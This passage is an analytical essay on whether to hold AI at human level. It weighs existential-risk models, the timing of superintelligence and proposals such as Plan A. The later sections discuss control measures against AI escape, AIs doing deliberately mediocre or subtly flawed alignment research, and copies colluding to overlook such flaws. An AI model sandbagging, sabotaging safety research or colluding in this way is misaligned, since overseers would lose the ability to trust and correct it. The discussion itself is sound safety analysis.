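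Well-staffed projects do better. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to search its Firefox browser for flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that each round has left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous model's discovery figures. Better models evidently find flaws that earlier ones miss, so defenders who have worked through one model's findings have to search again with the next.

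A ceiling on quality would help here, because it would give companies time to repair the flaws that the best permitted model can find. Attackers could still find other flaws by running more copies for longer, but each would take more computing to find. This works only if someone repairs the software. A small program that thousands of companies use but only one volunteer maintains could remain vulnerable for years.

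Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a letter in August urging companies to use the "defenders' window", the period in which AI gives defenders new ways to repair old weaknesses. The evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders are keeping up at finding flaws but falling behind at fixing them. Defenders are likely to have a harder time in biology, because a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients, while a software company can send a repair to a billion devices in a day.

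### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Faster science may be dangerous in general, not only in these cases. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this is due more to luck than to wise policy.

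Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, so only governments have built them. In 1933 nobody could have known that they would be this hard to build. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a few household items, even a tiny number of people willing to use one might have made cities uninhabitable.

The hypothesis itself is more precise. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives that condition three features:

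- governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- no authority can reliably make countries cooperate on global problems;
- people's motives vary so widely that some would act destructively even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

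Human-level AI could also turn a grey ball black without any new invention, a possibility that is easy to miss in the urn metaphor. This could happen if AI allowed millions of people to use a technology that only a few thousand experts can use now. People who want to avoid black balls would then have to worry about old discoveries as well as new ones.

Bostrom does not think stopping all technological progress is realistic or desirable. He suggests delaying the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but doubts this would be enough by itself. A world that could survive any black ball would need extremely effective policing to catch a lone attacker in time, and strong global government to restrain countries. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a device that records them constantly and AI checks the recordings for signs of danger. Human-level AI could probably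 do that work. It would also give a government almost everything it needed to prevent a revolt, so the protection could itself lead to disaster.

The weakest part of the argument is that nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. People have survived every invention so far, but this is only weak evidence against a black ball, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. The hypothesis also takes little account of defence. A discovery that would be fatal in one decade might be manageable in the next if vaccines, clean indoor air and good detection had become cheap, in which case the order of discoveries would matter more than their number.

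### When faster growth lowers the risk

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell take the opposite view in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They accept that new technology can raise the risk of catastrophe in any given year, but argue that faster growth usually lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever happens.

Part of their argument is about time. Suppose that each level of technology carries a certain risk per year. The total hazard is then

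*H* = the sum, over all levels, of (risk per year × years spent at that level),

and the chance of surviving is *e*^(−*H*). If technology develops twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level, so *H* halves. For example, a dangerous stage that lasts 50 years and carries a risk of 1 percent a year gives an *H* of 0.5 and a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. Passing through it in 25 years reduces that chance to 22 percent.

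The conclusion changes if the danger comes from making a discovery rather than living with it. Twenty discoveries that each carry a 2 percent risk pose the same total risk whether they take 20 years or 50. Faster progress does harm if it makes each discovery riskier by leaving people less time to take precautions.

| Source of the risk | Chance of catastrophe at normal speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|
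| 1 percent a year during a 50-year dangerous stage | 39% | 22% |
| 2 percent for each of 20 discoveries | 33% | 33% |
| The same discoveries, if haste doubles the risk of each | 33% | 56% |

The other part of the argument is that a richer society should spend a larger share of its income on safety. In the model, society can give up some consumption to buy safety. As people become richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, while the future they could lose becomes more valuable. If the benefit of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, somebody ten times richer loses only a hundredth as much from giving one up. Under good policy, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. Air pollution followed a similar path in many countries, rising with industry and falling once people could afford to clean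 it up.

This depends on the model's assumption that heavy spending can eventually reduce risk faster than technology raises it. That seems plausible for software, where companies can pay people or AI to repair flaws, and for epidemics, where governments can pay for vaccines and better ventilation. It is much less plausible for a mirror bacterium that had already spread through soil and oceans.

The wealth argument also depends on somebody choosing how much to spend on safety with everyone's interests in mind. But a company that publishes a dangerous method bears very little of the harm if a stranger misuses it, and a country that pays for global protection shares the benefit with countries that pay nothing. Becoming richer reduces these problems only if institutions also improve. The argument about time needs weaker assumptions, because it works even if nobody responds to the risk, provided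 that technology eventually reaches a safer level.

Bostrom and the two economists disagree mainly about whether the dangerous stage will end. If it ends once defences mature, it makes sense to get through it quickly. But if dangerous discoveries keep coming and each one can do irreversible harm, speeding up all science mostly leaves people less time to notice them and agree not to make them, as scientists did with mirror life.

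AI under a ceiling is unlikely to speed up all science equally. It would help most with thinking and least with building, testing and persuading institutions to change. In cryptography, AI has already sped up the discovery of weaknesses more than the replacement of old systems. In biology, slow laboratory work holds back attackers too, which is the most reassuring finding of the trial with novices. Cheap robotic laboratories would weaken that protection, though they would also help people develop vaccines.

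Speeding up defence while restricting the most dangerous work is therefore safer than speeding up everything, but the restrictions also hinder useful research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 percent because so many were harmless. It still bars virology and toxicology, the fields that also produce vaccines and antidotes. Anthropic lets approved organisations apply for a less restricted model, which is a reasonable compromise as long as someone checks the applicants and nobody steals the model.

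A ceiling could also make the dangerous stage last longer. If technology stalled after millions of people had gained access to expert skills but before good defences existed, the risk of a catastrophe would accumulate each year. At 1 percent a year, the chance of one within a century would be 63 percent.

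## Risks that stronger AI might have prevented

A ceiling that rules out a hostile superintelligence would also rule out a helpful one that might have prevented other disasters. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification includes catastrophes that happen because a powerful AI does not exist in time. They thought superintelligence was the best chance of surviving mature biotechnology and nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery), because it might predict and control events well enough to stop thousands of would-be biohackers. If fear of superintelligence delayed such control for decades, other global risks would grow.

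Some people expected a global system of control to need at least a limited superintelligence, such as AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposed "AI Nanny". This is doubtful, because enough copies of a human-level AI could probably do the monitoring. Stronger AI would matter more if survival depended on a vaccine or detector that no number of human-level researchers could invent, but nobody knows whether it ever will.

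### How long is it worth waiting?

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as people remain vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence adds to the state risks, but it reduces the step risk if researchers use the time to work on alignment.

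McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would cut this by about one percentage point. For the other dangers, McAleese used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which are also informed guesses. Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together add about 0.003 percent a year to the risk, roughly 1/300 of the reduction from a year of alignment research. New technologies other than AI, including engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, add about 8 percent over a century, or 0.09 percent a year.

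McAleese's steady decline would bring the risk from superintelligence to zero in 50 years, but research usually gets harder as the easy problems run out. Suppose instead that each year removes 2 percent of the *remaining* risk. The first year still removes one point, but the fifty-first removes only about a third of a point. If *p* is the initial risk from superintelligence, *r* is the rate at which it declines, and *h* is the yearly risk from everything else, the chance of surviving both dangers when superintelligence arrives after *t* years is

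*e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p* *e*^(−*rt*)).

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calculated the best time to stop waiting in a model of this kind. The best time is when the remaining risk from superintelligence has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*), because after that, another year adds more risk than it removes. The table shows the best delay for two rates of safety research, starting from McAleese's 50 percent. The faster rate, 10 percent a year, is Binder's example.

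| Yearly risk from other causes | Best delay at 2% a year | Total risk | Best delay at 10% a year | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 288 years | 1% | 71 years | 0.2% |
| 0.09% | 122 years | 14% | 39 years | 4% |
| 0.5% | 46 years | 36% | 23 years | 15% |
| 1% | 20 years | 45% | 17 years | 23% |

The second row uses McAleese's figure for new technologies. Human-level AI could raise the yearly risk by giving dangerous skills to many more people. If the risk rose from 0.09 to 0.5 percent a year, the best delay at the slower speed of research would fall from 122 years to 46. At about 2 percent a year, waiting would no longer help.

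Shortening the delay before building superintelligence does not make up for a higher yearly risk from pandemics and other threats. If that yearly risk is 0.5 percent, choosing the best date instead of building superintelligence immediately lowers the total risk from 50 to 36 percent. Bringing the yearly risk back down to 0.09 percent would lower the total to 14 percent. On these numbers, better defences against those other threats would reduce the total risk more than perfect timing would.

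Two of the model's simplifying assumptions could change the answer. The first is that a successful superintelligence would end all other risks, which is a lot to expect even of a very capable system. The second is that the risk from superintelligence only falls over time, but McAleese points out that cheaper hardware could let many small, careless groups build one later. McAleese therefore favours slowing down every risky technology while speeding up protective ones, so that a delay in AI does not leave people facing the other dangers without help.

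Binder adds that whoever decides when to go ahead with superintelligence may consider the risks they face themselves rather than those humanity faces. If safety research removes 10 percent of the risk from superintelligence each year, and the risk to humanity from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, people should wait until the risk from superintelligence falls to about 1 percent. A government that put the yearly risk of its own destruction at 1 percent would go ahead at about 9 percent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 8 percent could then make the world less safe, because that government would stop waiting.

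In this model, a catastrophe will eventually happen under a permanent ceiling if the yearly risk always stays above some fixed level, however low. Binder therefore concludes that people should build superintelligence at some point, however dangerous it is. But at 0.09 percent a year, the accumulated risk takes about 770 years to reach 50 percent, and at 0.5 percent it takes about 140. If people kept reducing the yearly risk fast enough, the accumulated risk might never reach 50 percent.

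### The deaths that delay leaves uncured

Waiting for superintelligence could also lead to many deaths besides those from catastrophes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

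His first calculation is simple. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

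Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time. His result has almost the same form as Binder's, but the background rate is each person's chance of dying rather than the chance that humanity ends. If people have 40 years left, that rate is 2.5 percent a year, nearly 30 times the 0.09 percent in the table. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 2 percent a year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to build superintelligence at once, compared with a wait of 122 years under Binder's. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about nine years instead of 39.

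Small changes in what people value also greatly change the best length of delay under Bostrom's formula. In the case where the best delay is zero, it becomes about 22 years if people value each future year of life 3 percent less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it returns to zero. Bostrom tries many combinations and finds that long delays make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety research is neither very fast nor very slow.

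His most elaborate models favour getting to AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers could make unusually fast progress during the pause because they would have the real system to study. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A brief ceiling near human level fits this advice quite well, but a permanent one does not.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom's own earlier work shows that very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake if the delays make extinction less likely. Häggström also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world should consent before anyone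 takes that risk. Bostrom says that he leaves future generations for later work and that his results alone do not support any policy. But the case for haste depends on leaving those generations out, so it is a poor guide for anyone who cares what happens after their own lifetime.

### What human-level AI could cure

The comparison also changes if AI under a ceiling can do much of the medical work. Bostrom's 97 percent threshold assumes that people who give up superintelligence have only 40 years left. If human-level AI doubled that to 80 years, the threshold would fall only to 94 percent, but if it raised it to 700 years, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. A treatment for ageing would therefore weaken Bostrom's case far more than better cancer drugs, which would have little effect.

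Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough would make waiting for safer superintelligence less harmful. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would harm them less than waiting ten years does at present death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could overturn his conclusion. He argues that AI just short of AGI is unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. That is a good reason not to count on new cures during a pause of a year or two. But a ceiling that lasted for decades would leave plenty of time for trials, and human-level AI could run far more research in parallel than medicine does today.

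Many defences against catastrophe also don't require superintelligence. AI has already found many software flaws, and human-level AI could supply large numbers of competent researchers to work on vaccines and air filters. A ceiling would rule out only what superintelligence could add beyond what human-level AI could do. That loss might be small for most diseases and large for ageing, which biologists understand much less well.

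### Putting the AI researchers to work on alignment

A pause at human level could also make superintelligence safer when it came. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes the most detailed version, Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both countries would stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They would then run millions or billions of copies, many of them working on alignment.

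Alexander expects the danger from AI to fall and other dangers to rise during the delay, until "they meet in the middle and we delayed too long". He thinks this point is decades rather than centuries away, which is close to the lower rows of the table. He worries more that the agreement would collapse before then.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he says it is plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years. He thinks three months would be far too short, even with expert AI help. Developers would probably have to stop and redo a training run several times, and some failures could stay hidden until it was too late to correct them. Plan A would therefore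 let the pause continue until alignment was solved. Even so, he puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15 percent.

The AIs doing the research might themselves be misaligned. Plan A proposes keeping them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and having AIs from rival companies and countries monitor them. These precautions could stop an escape, but they are less useful against bad research. An AI could do mediocre work on purpose, or propose an alignment method with a flaw that only it understood. Human reviewers would find this hard to detect, because there is no simple test of whether alignment research is correct. Other copies of the same model might overlook the flaw or deliberately ignore it.

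Plan A is meant to get around this by starting with limited tasks and using the results to build AI that people can trust with harder ones. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* partly supports doing this near human level. It argues that handing over safety work is safest when AI is only slightly more capable than the work requires, because control stops working once systems are capable enough. The AI would still have to be free of hidden plans against people and good enough at the work to align its successors. A pause gives researchers more time to check both, but they still need a method for doing so.

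Companies might also prefer to use the copies for something more profitable. In a discussion of *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, one reply suggests that spending a constant share of a company's resources on alignment, such as 5 percent, might be enough, because the workforce would become more capable as alignment became harder. This assumes that the workforce improves at least as fast as alignment gets harder. A law could set a higher share. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) cites an example from the AI Futures Project in which at least 25 percent of computing power goes to published safety research.

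In Gan's own model, the risk depends heavily on whether that research works. In his scenario, the rise from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A laboratory could instead delay development for a year and put all its computing power into safety research. If its computing power doubles every six months, it would then need only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to follow the original path, and could use the rest for more safety research. In Gan's main example, a policy of this kind cuts the risk to 8 percent.

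But if safety research is less than about 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the risk within Gan's monthly limit without a delay of more than a year. Nobody has measured this productivity, and the risk figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. The scenario also places much of the danger before AI outperforms top experts, so a pause that began at that point would be too late to prevent it. AI already in use would still pose some risk each month during the pause.

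A pause at human level might never start. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that human-level AI would be so profitable that companies would fight any limit. It also argues that this AI would probably speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. Anger about lost jobs might create enough public support to overcome the companies' resistance, but nobody can be sure of that in advance.

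Bostrom worries about the opposite failure, in which a temporary pause never ends. He compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer another decade of safety research, while the old and the sick, who would gain most from ending the pause early, would keep dying. Competition between countries would normally prevent an endless pause, but an international agreement strong enough to enforce a ceiling would remove much of that competition.
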